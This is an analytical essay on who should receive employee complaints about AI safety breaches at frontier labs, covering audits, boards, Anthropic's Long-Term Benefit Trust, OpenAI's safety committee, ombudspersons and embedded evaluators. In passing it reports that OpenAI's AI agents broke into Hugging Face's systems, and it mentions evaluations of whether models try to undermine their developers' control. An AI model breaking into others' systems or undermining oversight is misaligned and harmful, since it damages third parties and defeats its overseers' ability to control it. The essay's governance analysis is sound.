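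AI safety audits can be divided into three levels. A model-level audit examines the model itself, including whether the tests of its dangerous capabilities are valid. A system-level audit covers the surrounding safeguards, such as monitoring and access controls. A governance-level audit checks whether the right people make decisions with the right information, and whether the company follows its safety framework.

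Auditors mostly follow a plan approved by the board, but Gomez and colleagues recommend unscheduled reviews when something unexpected happens, such as when a company deploys a model without the required safety sign-offs. Such a review gives only limited assurance and takes six to eight weeks, which is too slow for deciding whether to restrict a model that is already in use. In "the missed test", the company should run the evaluation immediately and let the auditors find out afterwards why nobody had noticed the gap before launch.

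A governance-level audit would probably find nothing wrong in "the disputed sign-off", because the safety officer read the results and signed. Gomez and colleagues recognise this weakness and cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. The researcher would need a model-level audit, which Gomez and colleagues rate as the most expensive kind and the most disruptive to releases.

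Even so, a model-level audit does not always require full access to the model. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to reach dangerous capabilities. METR worked from documentation, without access to the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and recommended improvements. The researcher's complaint raises a similar question about method, so an outside reviewer might be able to settle or at least narrow that question in the same way.

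Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. This would suit disputes over safety judgements, since the specialists would not be colleagues of the person who approved the model, and the audit executive could limit what they saw. A company could instead recruit auditors from its safety team, but they would need to avoid auditing controls they had recently helped design.

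Auditors could also examine the complaint process by sampling closed cases. They might check whether Compliance had consulted experts with a stake in the outcome, or had treated breaches of the framework as safety concerns and so avoided a formal investigation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is another reason for developers to consider internal audit. Signatories must make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the assessment.

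Auditors normally cannot order a correction. If they found the testing in "the disputed sign-off" inadequate, they would tell the board, and the directors would have to decide whether to overrule the executives.

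## The board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as recipients

A company's board can overrule its executives, which no compliance officer or auditor can do. Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees can elect most of the board. Directors and trustees are less involved in daily work than the responsible scaling officer or the compliance team, so complaints are less often about their own decisions. But most of them work part-time, and they rely heavily on the executives they supervise for information about the company's models.

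### Three roles for a governing body

A governing body can take part in a complaints system in three ways.

- As a first recipient, it gets the complaint directly from the employee and arranges an investigation.
- As a place of appeal, it reconsiders a case that someone else has decided, usually because the complainant is dissatisfied.
- As an overseer of the channel, it checks that the people who handle complaints do so properly, without deciding individual cases itself.

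Receiving complaints first takes the most time. Someone has to read every complaint, including the trivial and mistaken ones, and may have to respond within days if a model is already in use. A body that hears appeals sees fewer cases, and an investigator has already collected the evidence for them. An overseer can do much of its work at quarterly meetings if it sees regular figures and can look into particular cases.

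In "the missed test", sending the complaint to the board first would add little, because the directors would probably just ask compliance staff to check the records. An appeal to the board would be more useful to the researcher in "the disputed sign-off", because the person who approved the model may also have the last word on the complaint. In "the misled board", the accused executives may control every office below the board, so the employee needs a way to contact a director without going through them.

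### The directors' legal duty to oversee

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, as is OpenAI's main operating company. Under Delaware law, directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to learn about serious wrongdoing in their company. The rule comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing important information to them. Delaware's Supreme Court later said that directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any such system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

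*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how the duty applies to safety. In 2015, listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, and a shareholder sued the directors. According to the complaint, managers had known for years about positive listeria tests, but the board had no committee on food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report such problems to it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so the court considered food safety essential to the business and expected the directors to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

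A court could well take the same view of catastrophic risk at a company whose main business is building advanced AI. A complaints channel that ended with the responsible scaling officer would then resemble the arrangement at Blue Bell, where warnings reached management but not the board. But the duty requires only that important information reach the directors, so they can meet it by overseeing a channel that someone else runs, without reading every complaint.

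The duty is also hard to enforce. Shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, and they seldom win. Delaware's courts apply the duty mainly to breaches of law and are reluctant to second-guess directors about business risks. "The missed test" probably involves a breach of SB 53, so directors who knew about it and did nothing would be taking a legal risk. If the researcher in "the disputed sign-off" wrote to the directors, the directors would take less legal risk by accepting the safety officer's judgement.

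A director who has read a complaint about a possible breach of law can no longer claim to have been unaware of the problem, and ignoring the complaint could later be evidence of bad faith. Telling a compliance officer may not have the same legal effect.

### Accounting complaints at listed companies

US law puts directors in charge of handling one kind of complaint. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under a rule that resulted from the Act, the board's audit committee at companies listed on American stock exchanges must set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. The procedures must let employees raise concerns about accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. The committee's members must be independent, and they can hire their own lawyers and advisers at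 the company's expense.

Anthropic came under this rule when its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The LTBT's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of them. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. But controlled companies still need an independent audit committee, which must take accounting complaints.

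The rule does not cover safety complaints, so an engineer who reports a missing biological weapons test has no right to send the report to the audit committee. Anthropic could voluntarily extend the committee's channel to safety complaints, and the committee would already have the anonymous reporting line and the power to hire outside investigators. However, people usually join an audit committee for their knowledge of finance, so a committee responsible for safety would probably be a better choice.

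The listing could matter more in "the misled board". Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to investigate. If the executives had repeated the false claim about the safeguard to investors, the employee might have this protection as well as any under SB 53. If they had made the claim only to the directors, it would be harder to describe as a fraud on shareholders.

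### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has a board committee for safety. In September 2024 the company announced that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would become an independent oversight committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
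- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

The committee's membership may have changed since then. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it receives reports on monitoring after release. Together with the full board, it can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns.

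When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its commitments to Delaware's Attorney General made this power more explicit. The SSC, a committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the business, can require safety measures or halt a release even if the model is within the risk thresholds that would otherwise permit it. In "the disputed sign-off", where nobody has broken a rule, the SSC could stop the release without finding any wrongdoing if it agreed with the researcher that the evidence was too weak.

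The board's Audit Committee has dealt with some misconduct reports, while safety concerns can go to the SSC. This division is reasonable, but a complaint that executives misled the board about safety is both a safety concern and an allegation of executive misconduct, so the two committees would have to agree which should lead the investigation.

### Authority without much time or information

A committee such as the SSC can order executives to delay a release, whereas a compliance officer can only try to persuade them.

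Time is a bigger problem. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have other commitments and cannot interview a dozen engineers about a disputed evaluation, so they would have to hire an investigator. They may also miss an urgent complaint between meetings unless a staff member watches for one.

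Technical knowledge varies between committees. Kolter works on machine learning and could probably follow an argument about whether testers had tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. Narasimhan and Liddell do not come from AI research and would have to rely on an expert. However, Narasimhan runs a company whose products depend on clinical trials, which may help him with general questions about weak evidence.

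Directors also depend on executives for information. Company leaders choose what to include in the SSC's briefings, and a director who has heard only a confident summary may not know what to ask. The committee also meets regularly with representatives of OpenAI's safety and security teams, which gives it some protection against this. A complaint sent straight to a director helps in a similar way because it has not passed through management. This is a good reason to let some complaints reach directors directly, even if they then hand most of the work to someone else.

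Some of Anthropic's Risk Reports need approval from both the board and the LTBT. A researcher who complained that one of these reports was wrong would be asking both bodies to reconsider something they had approved, and directors might defend their decision.

### The letter from three dismissed OpenAI researchers

In October 2026 Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI had just dismissed from its safety staff, wrote to the company's SSC, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They explained in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they were writing because "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

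OpenAI's AI agents had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the break-in independently. News of the dismissals came out on 1 October, and the three published their letter a week later, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

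Each of the three described a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The letter also said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor.

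OpenAI disputed this account. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information, but did not disclose the details. It added in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

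In the letter, Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep an open culture with clear rules for working with outside groups. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. None of the three bodies appears to have replied publicly.

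The letter gives some evidence about whom safety staff regard as overseers. These three knew the company well, and they wrote not only to the SSC but also to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI internally and cannot overrule the executives. They may have wanted as many influential readers as possible. But an employee who is unsure which body can act on a complaint might reasonably do the same, and each body might then assume that another was dealing with it.

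The case shows much less about OpenAI's formal channel. The three had already lost their jobs, and they published their letter instead of filing it confidentially. The letter mentions no earlier report to Compliance or the Integrity Line, so it does not show how either would have handled one. It is mainly about the dismissals and their effect on colleagues, and does not allege a particular breach of the Preparedness Framework. Without the evidence behind OpenAI's decision, outsiders cannot tell which account of the dismissals is right.

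According to the letter, Balesni had discussed his work on industry-wide commitments with board members and senior executives. Such informal access can give directors information that management has not filtered. But the three also complained that employees could no longer tell which conversations were safe. A written rule that any employee may send a safety complaint, with supporting documents, to a named director would remove some of that doubt.

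### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to keep the company to its public mission. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the company sold shares to the public, states that the LTBT can generally elect and remove the Class T directors, who now make up a majority of the board's authorised seats.

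The trust has five seats, one of them empty in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

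Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees themselves.

The trustees have some rights to information besides receiving the Risk Reports. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, explained that Anthropic must give them advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. When it was published, the agreement that governs the trust was not public, so outsiders could not check whether the trustees had a wider right to see test results or question staff.

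Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, an early post about its safety framework, set a goal of giving the board and the LTBT enough oversight "to identify any areas of non-compliance". The trustees can hardly do this if they see only what executives send them. But no published Anthropic policy appears to name the LTBT as a recipient of complaints.

### How the founders' votes limit the trust

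Anthropic's seven co-founders also have a special share, called Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of every director the LTBT does not choose. The Class T share carries no vote on those matters. So the trustees can elect a majority of the board, while the founders choose the remaining directors and can outvote the public on most other questions. Lichtenberg explains that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the group holding it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

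The founders cannot use this share to vote out the LTBT's directors, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The filing does create a further class of shares for employees, with votes on "certain limited matters". Even if the founders never used such a power, trustees considering a confrontation would have to take it into account.

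The LTBT can also lose its majority when one of its seats is vacant. Before the share offering, four of the board's seven seats belonged to the LTBT. One of those four had been empty since May, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote, according to loops. In "the misled board", an accused chief executive ought to have such a conflict. In "the disputed sign-off", where nobody accuses him of anything, he might be able to cast the deciding vote on a release he had already approved.

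### Whether the trust should receive complaints

The best reason to involve the LTBT is that the founders neither sit on it nor elect its members. Dario Amodei is a director, and Daniela Amodei chairs the board. The responsible scaling officer is probably a founder too. An employee whose complaint concerns a founder might therefore doubt that the board would treat it fairly, even though the LTBT can elect most of the directors. The trustees also have no shares that would lose value if Anthropic delayed a model.

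Trustees could be influenced by the prospect of a job at Anthropic as well as by money. One trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the LTBT in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that this affected his work as a trustee, but an employee might reasonably wonder whether a trustee who hoped for a job at Anthropic would want to investigate its executives. A waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company would help.

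It is also unclear whether the trustees have the staff, budget or access to test results they would need to investigate. Mowshowitz considers the LTBT suited to good governance in general rather than to AI safety. None of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Stubbs has spent his career weighing scientific evidence and has written about whether AI-assisted research is reproducible. If someone explained how the tests worked, he might be a good judge of whether the evidence in "the disputed sign-off" was strong enough.

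The trustees also appear to have no general power to order a correction, such as a new test or the withdrawal of a model. They can refuse to approve the few Risk Reports that need their consent, and they can replace directors. But removing a director would be an extreme response to a missed test, and it would not get the test done.

Anthropic could involve the LTBT in three ways. The first is to let employees send complaints to it directly. This would give them a recipient that the founders do not control, but the trustees would probably have to pass the case back to the company or hire an outside investigator. Employees might also lose some legal protection, because SB 53 may not protect disclosures to a trustee.

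Anthropic could instead send the trustees copies of certain reports, such as those that accuse an executive or allege a false statement to the board. People with the necessary access would still investigate, and the executives would know that the trustees were aware of the complaint. This would require few resources. The main risks are that the complaint would be harder to keep confidential because more people would see it, and that a trustee may assume someone else is acting on it. The case manager could remove the complainant's name and ask the trustees to confirm that they have read the report.

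The third way is to let employees appeal to the trustees if the board rejects a serious complaint or fails to act on it. This fits the trustees' powers better than direct receipt, because they would be judging whether the directors had done their job, and they can replace most of the directors. They would also start with an existing file. Anthropic should probably offer both copies and appeals for complaints about executives, and should consider direct receipt only if it gives the trustees their own investigator.

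### Taking "the misled board" to each body

In "the misled board", the directors have an advantage that no other investigator has, because they already hold the report the executives gave them. They need to compare it with the original test results and find out what the executives knew. The comparison should take little technical knowledge, unless the executives argue that the failed test was invalid or that a later one replaced it.

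The employee should not write to the whole board, because the accused may be on it. At Anthropic, the complaint could go to Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, or to the safety and risk committee. Those directors could order the company to preserve its records, hire outside lawyers and a technical expert, and hold back the model while they investigated. At OpenAI, the SSC would be the natural choice, because it can halt the release and may have received the false briefing itself.

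A board may find it harder to act on an investigation's findings than to reach them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. People still dispute what happened, and a later review found that trust had broken down between the board and Altman. The episode suggests that the legal power to dismiss an executive may not be enough if staff and investors take the executive's side. A board with an independent investigator's written findings would be better able to explain its decision to both groups.

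The LTBT would be a poor first recipient in this case because the trustees would have to ask the directors to obtain the test records and hold back the model. That would be so even if the false statement was in a Risk Report, when the trustees would have good reason to want the truth because the executives had misled them too. The trustees would be more useful if the directors received the complaint and did nothing, perhaps because the directors did not want to challenge a founder. The trustees could then demand an explanation and, if necessary, replace the directors they had elected.

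Anthropic would need to set a short deadline for such an appeal. By October 2026 the trustees had left a board seat empty for about five months, and an employee who reports that a safeguard has failed may need an answer within days.

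## Ombudspersons and other independent recipients

Some employees will not want to take a complaint to anyone who runs or governs the company. An ombudsperson is the usual alternative, but companies use the word for two jobs. An organisational ombudsperson gives confidential advice and stays out of formal cases. An external ombudsperson, often a lawyer or a specialist firm, takes formal reports and passes them to the company. An employee who confuses the two could believe a case is open when nobody has told the company about the problem.

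### The organisational ombudsperson

The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) sets the profession's existing rules beside proposed changes. Both versions rest on four principles:

- Independence: the ombudsperson reports as high in the organisation as possible, chooses the office's staff and manages its budget.
- Impartiality: the ombudsperson has no stake in the outcome and does not argue for either side.
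- Informality: conversations are off the record, and the ombudsperson does not conduct formal investigations, rule on disputes or take part in discipline.
- Confidentiality: the ombudsperson protects the names of visitors and what they said, but may disclose it to prevent an imminent risk of serious harm.

Within those limits, an ombudsperson can still explain which formal channels exist, take a question to a manager with the employee's permission, or bring two people together. If several researchers separately mention that they had no time to finish their tests, the ombudsperson can warn the company's leaders about the pattern without identifying anyone.

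But telling an organisational ombudsperson does not normally count as telling the company. Under the standards, an ombudsperson is not authorised to receive notice of complaints on the organisation's behalf unless the law requires it. The final draft of the revised standards, which the association sent to members in June 2026, keeps that rule, according to Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026). The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) urges every US state to adopt a model law that contains the same rule.

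This could seriously disadvantage an employee. SB 53 requires monthly updates after a disclosure through the company's internal process, but a private talk with an ombudsperson probably does not trigger them. If the company later dismissed the employee, it could argue that nobody involved in the decision knew about the complaint. The ombudsperson would be a poor witness, because the standards require the office to destroy identifying records and resist disclosing what the employee said.

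### External ombudspersons and hotline vendors

An external ombudsperson puts the company on notice. The EU Whistleblower Directive lets outsiders run a company's reporting channel, and its recitals mention outside lawyers as an example. The employee tells the ombudsperson what happened, and the ombudsperson asks follow-up questions, removes the employee's name on request, and sends a report to the office the company has designated. That office can send the employee questions through the ombudsperson, and the company is still responsible for investigating the complaint and deciding what to do about it.

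If the ombudsperson is a lawyer, the client is usually the company. The employee should therefore find out whether the lawyer's contract forbids giving the company the employee's name, even if the company asks for it.

Ombudspersons, like other independent recipients, can work outside the company. *An Introduction to a Resource Repository of Working Papers for Comment* mentions MWI, a Boston firm that supplies organisational ombudspersons to its clients. Anyone unsure whether they are talking to an ombudsperson or another independent recipient can ask whether the conversation counts as a report to the company.

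A hotline vendor hosts a form or telephone line and relays messages. It can protect anonymity well, but it does not assess complaints, and the company decides who reads them. Anthropic, for example, has used the vendor NAVEX and had the reports sent to its responsible scaling officer.

### Taking "the disputed sign-off" to an ombudsperson

An organisational ombudsperson might settle "the disputed sign-off" in an afternoon. The safety officer may never have heard the researcher's full argument. With the researcher's permission, the ombudsperson could arrange a meeting where the two agree on one further test whose result could change the safety officer's mind. Neither has to accuse the other, which makes it easier for the safety officer to give way.

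The same conversation could also waste time. The safety officer can decline to meet, and the ombudsperson cannot order a test or delay the release. If the company plans to release the model in ten days and the researcher spends eight of them waiting for a meeting, the researcher would have no case on file and only two days to open one. Under the standards, using the ombudsperson is voluntary, so the researcher can file a formal complaint on the same day they contact the ombudsperson and withdraw it if the meeting goes well.

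An external ombudsperson would put the complaint on file at once. However, colleagues might still recognise the researcher from the argument, and a lawyer who does not understand the tests could not easily rewrite it to hide its source. If the contract requires the ombudsperson to send every safety report to the safety officer, going through the ombudsperson delays the report and gains the researcher little. The contract should let the ombudsperson choose another recipient when the complaint challenges the usual recipient's decision.

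### What the Future of Life Institute found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, scored eight AI companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on many features. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The three Chinese developers scored 0.5 or less.

One feature was an "Ombudsperson Channel", for which OpenAI and Meta scored 10 and the other six scored zero. But the institute defined the channel as one run by an outsourced whistleblowing service provider, which could be a hotline vendor, so a score of 10 doesn't show that employees can talk to an ombudsperson of either kind. Anthropic's zero is puzzling, since in 2024 an employee had described a reporting platform run by an outside firm. Anthropic also scored zero for making its policy accessible, so the scorers may not have had the details.

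OpenAI, Google and Meta scored 6 and Anthropic scored 4 for having a provably independent person or department, ideally attached to the board, to receive reports. No company scored above zero for letting employees appeal the outcome of an investigation.

The Future of Life Institute also surveyed the companies twice in 2025. In the later survey, it asked who had primary responsibility for the whistleblowing system. OpenAI and Google DeepMind named the board or its audit committee, together with the compliance or legal department and human resources, while xAI named only compliance or legal. Anthropic appears to have left the question blank. When asked who could receive reports, OpenAI and Google DeepMind selected an external third party, but no company selected "Ombudsperson".

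These answers are self-reported. All four companies claimed that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. But in the July survey, xAI had told the Future of Life Institute that investigations needed management's approval. It may have changed its rules within months, or a different person may have filled in the form. Google DeepMind claimed to acknowledge reports within seven days, but Google had scored zero on this in the policy analysis. The results are also dated, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since revised their policies.

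### Embedded evaluators

An ombudsperson seldom knows enough to judge whether a dangerous-capability test was good, but outside evaluators do, and in 2026 some of them began working in the AI companies' offices.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Their role would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments" and reporting incidents, according to the pledge as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). A noncompliance report concerns such adherence, so the pledge could be read to cover investigating one.

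Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions.

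OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.

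None of these published terms appears to make evaluators recipients of staff complaints. The terms contain no promise to keep an employee's name from the company, and no instructions for handling an allegation outside the agreed assessment. An employee might also hesitate to contact an evaluator after the October dismissals at OpenAI, since Tomek Korbak said the company had faulted his communications with METR. SB 53's list of protected recipients does not clearly include evaluators.

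Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In "the disputed sign-off", Apollo might be able to establish the facts independently by repeating the test with more effort, if its access covered the model. In "the misled board", the question is what the executives knew, and the best evidence might be an employee's account of a meeting. Apollo could not publish that account unless OpenAI attested to it, although it could disclose that OpenAI had refused to do so.

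Evaluators would be more useful for investigating technical questions than for receiving complaints. A case manager could log the researcher's complaint, remove the name and ask METR whether the testing was strong enough. METR already investigates incidents, and in July 2026 it published proposals on what outside investigators of AI misbehaviour should ask, what access they need and how to share their findings. But an evaluator can also have a self-review problem. If METR had already accepted the tests in a published assessment, another organisation should examine the complaint.

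### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

The company normally pays an ombudsperson and can close the office, so an ombudsperson who annoys executives may worry about the next budget. The American Bar Association recommends that the office control its own budget and report to senior leaders rather than to a department that could influence it. It also recommends that an ombudsperson not double as a compliance officer, and that the ombudsperson have separate lawyers, and a dedicated fund to pay them, if he or she and the company are on opposite sides of a lawsuit. The International Ombuds Association's June draft would also forbid retaliation against ombuds staff, according to Ombuds Blog.

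These protections do not stop a company from letting a contract lapse. An external ombudsperson would benefit more from a fixed term that the company could end early only with the consent of independent directors.

METR relies on donations and accepts no money from AI companies or from donors directed by their employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies to run their models. By contrast, Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

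Gyges argues that METR is still not independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would force it to step aside. He also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. The second objection seems more serious, because METR can declare a friendship or assign someone else but cannot do its work without access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for allowing more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had involved. An evaluator investigating a complaint against these companies' executives could reasonably worry that they would offer less next time.

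### Access to secret material

A company may refuse to show an outsider the evidence because it contains trade secrets or could help someone build a weapon. An ombudsperson who only passes on reports can often manage without it, but someone investigating the disputed sign-off needs it because the dispute is about the prompts and the model's answers.

Evaluators already handle confidential material. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A company could restrict access to a complaint file in the same way, which would also protect the complainant.

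An independent investigator may see evidence that it has no right to publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Such redactions seriously limit what the public can learn. They would matter less in a complaint, where the directors could read the full findings, provided the company's managers had no right to edit them first.

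### Getting an answer

None of these outsiders can force a company to reply. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but bank supervisors have the legal power to demand answers, whereas METR relies on an agreement with Anthropic. An evaluator can put some pressure on a company by publicly reporting that it refused to answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings don't affect decisions.

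In the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Including people with authority would give a complaint more force than sending it to an outside organisation alone. The organisation could explain the technical problem to directors who might otherwise accept the executives' account, and a regulator might be able to demand records. However, more people would read the complaint, and any of them might recognise its author.

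The letter did not name the independent organisation. A hotline vendor could supply the anonymity but not the expertise, so a company that lists an "external third party" among its recipients has not necessarily done what the letter asked. An organisation like METR has the expertise, but would need a written agreement authorising it to take complaints from staff, see the relevant records and go straight to a board committee if managers missed a deadline for replying. The agreement should also prevent the company from withdrawing access while a case is open.

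## When the recipient is implicated

Even when a company offers several recipients, an employee will sometimes send a complaint to someone it implicates. The employee may not know who approved a launch, or may blame a manager who turns out to have followed an executive's orders. The company then has to give the case to someone else, and who that should be depends on how the original recipient is involved.

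### Four degrees of involvement

A recipient can be involved in a complaint in four ways, listed here roughly from the most serious to the least:

- Accused: the complaint alleges that the recipient did something wrong, such as lying to the board.
- Responsible for the decision: the recipient made or approved the disputed decision, but nobody alleges bad faith.
- Connected through management: the recipient reports to the accused person or manages them.
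- Financially interested: the recipient stands to gain or lose money depending on the outcome.

An accused person should take part only as a witness. Someone who approved the disputed decision has already weighed the evidence, so they should answer the criticism but not judge it. A subordinate of the accused is in a harder position than the accused's manager, because an adverse finding could end the subordinate's career. The manager may worry about looking like a poor supervisor, but can usually still order a correction.

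Financial conflicts are harder to deal with because, at a company that pays its staff partly in shares, nearly everyone gains when a model launches on time. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would leave almost nobody inside to investigate. It makes more sense to exclude only people whose pay depends on the launch in question, and to bring in an outside investigator when the accusation is serious enough.

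Anthropic's published rules for complaints cover only part of this list. The RSP lets staff complain to someone who does not report to the responsible scaling officer (RSO), and it brings in a board member when a complaint is about the RSO's conduct. It has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive or the president, and its complaint rules do not mention financial or family ties.

Anthropic are much stricter about the outside experts who review their Risk Reports. Neither the reviewers nor anyone above them in their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, romantic partner or housemate who works there. Any executive who owns Anthropic shares would fail that test. Applying the test to every complaint would be impractical, but it would be a sensible standard for whoever investigates a founder.

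### Anthropic's substitutes for the RSO

In 2024, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was the director responsible for reports that bypassed the RSO. Reports about the RSO's behaviour would still have gone to her under the policy that Anthropic published in December 2025, which, as AIWI noted, sent them directly to the president.

She was not a very independent substitute. She and Jared Kaplan, the RSO at the time, were both co-founders. She is also the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei (Fortune, 2026). If the researcher in "the disputed sign-off" had challenged an approval that the RSO and the chief executive gave jointly, the complaint would have gone from one approver to the other's sister. The researcher would also have had to present a disagreement about evidence as a complaint about the RSO's behaviour.

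The February 2026 policy removed that last difficulty by letting staff choose a recipient from a list of senior leaders. The researcher can now avoid the RSO without accusing them of anything. This is an improvement for disputes between colleagues who have to go on working together.

The RSP requires the inclusion of a board member, but not one who is independent of management. Both Amodeis were directors in October 2026, according to loops, so Anthropic could comply by sending a report about the RSO to the president, as it did under the old policy. It could fix this by naming an independent director.

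### OpenAI's conflict check

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) commits OpenAI to sending a misconduct report to the right team "after confirming no conflicts of interest exist". This check could cover any employee and all four degrees of involvement, and it does not rely on the reporter to notice a conflict. But the policy does not define a conflict for this purpose or specify who checks for one.

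The conflict-of-interest check also comes only at the start. After gathering the facts, the investigator reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". If that manager approved the launch in question, having checked the investigator does not help much. OpenAI should repeat the check before anyone rules on the findings. It should also extend the check to AI safety concerns, such as a disputed sign-off, for which the policy provides none.

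### Following "the misled board" up the chain

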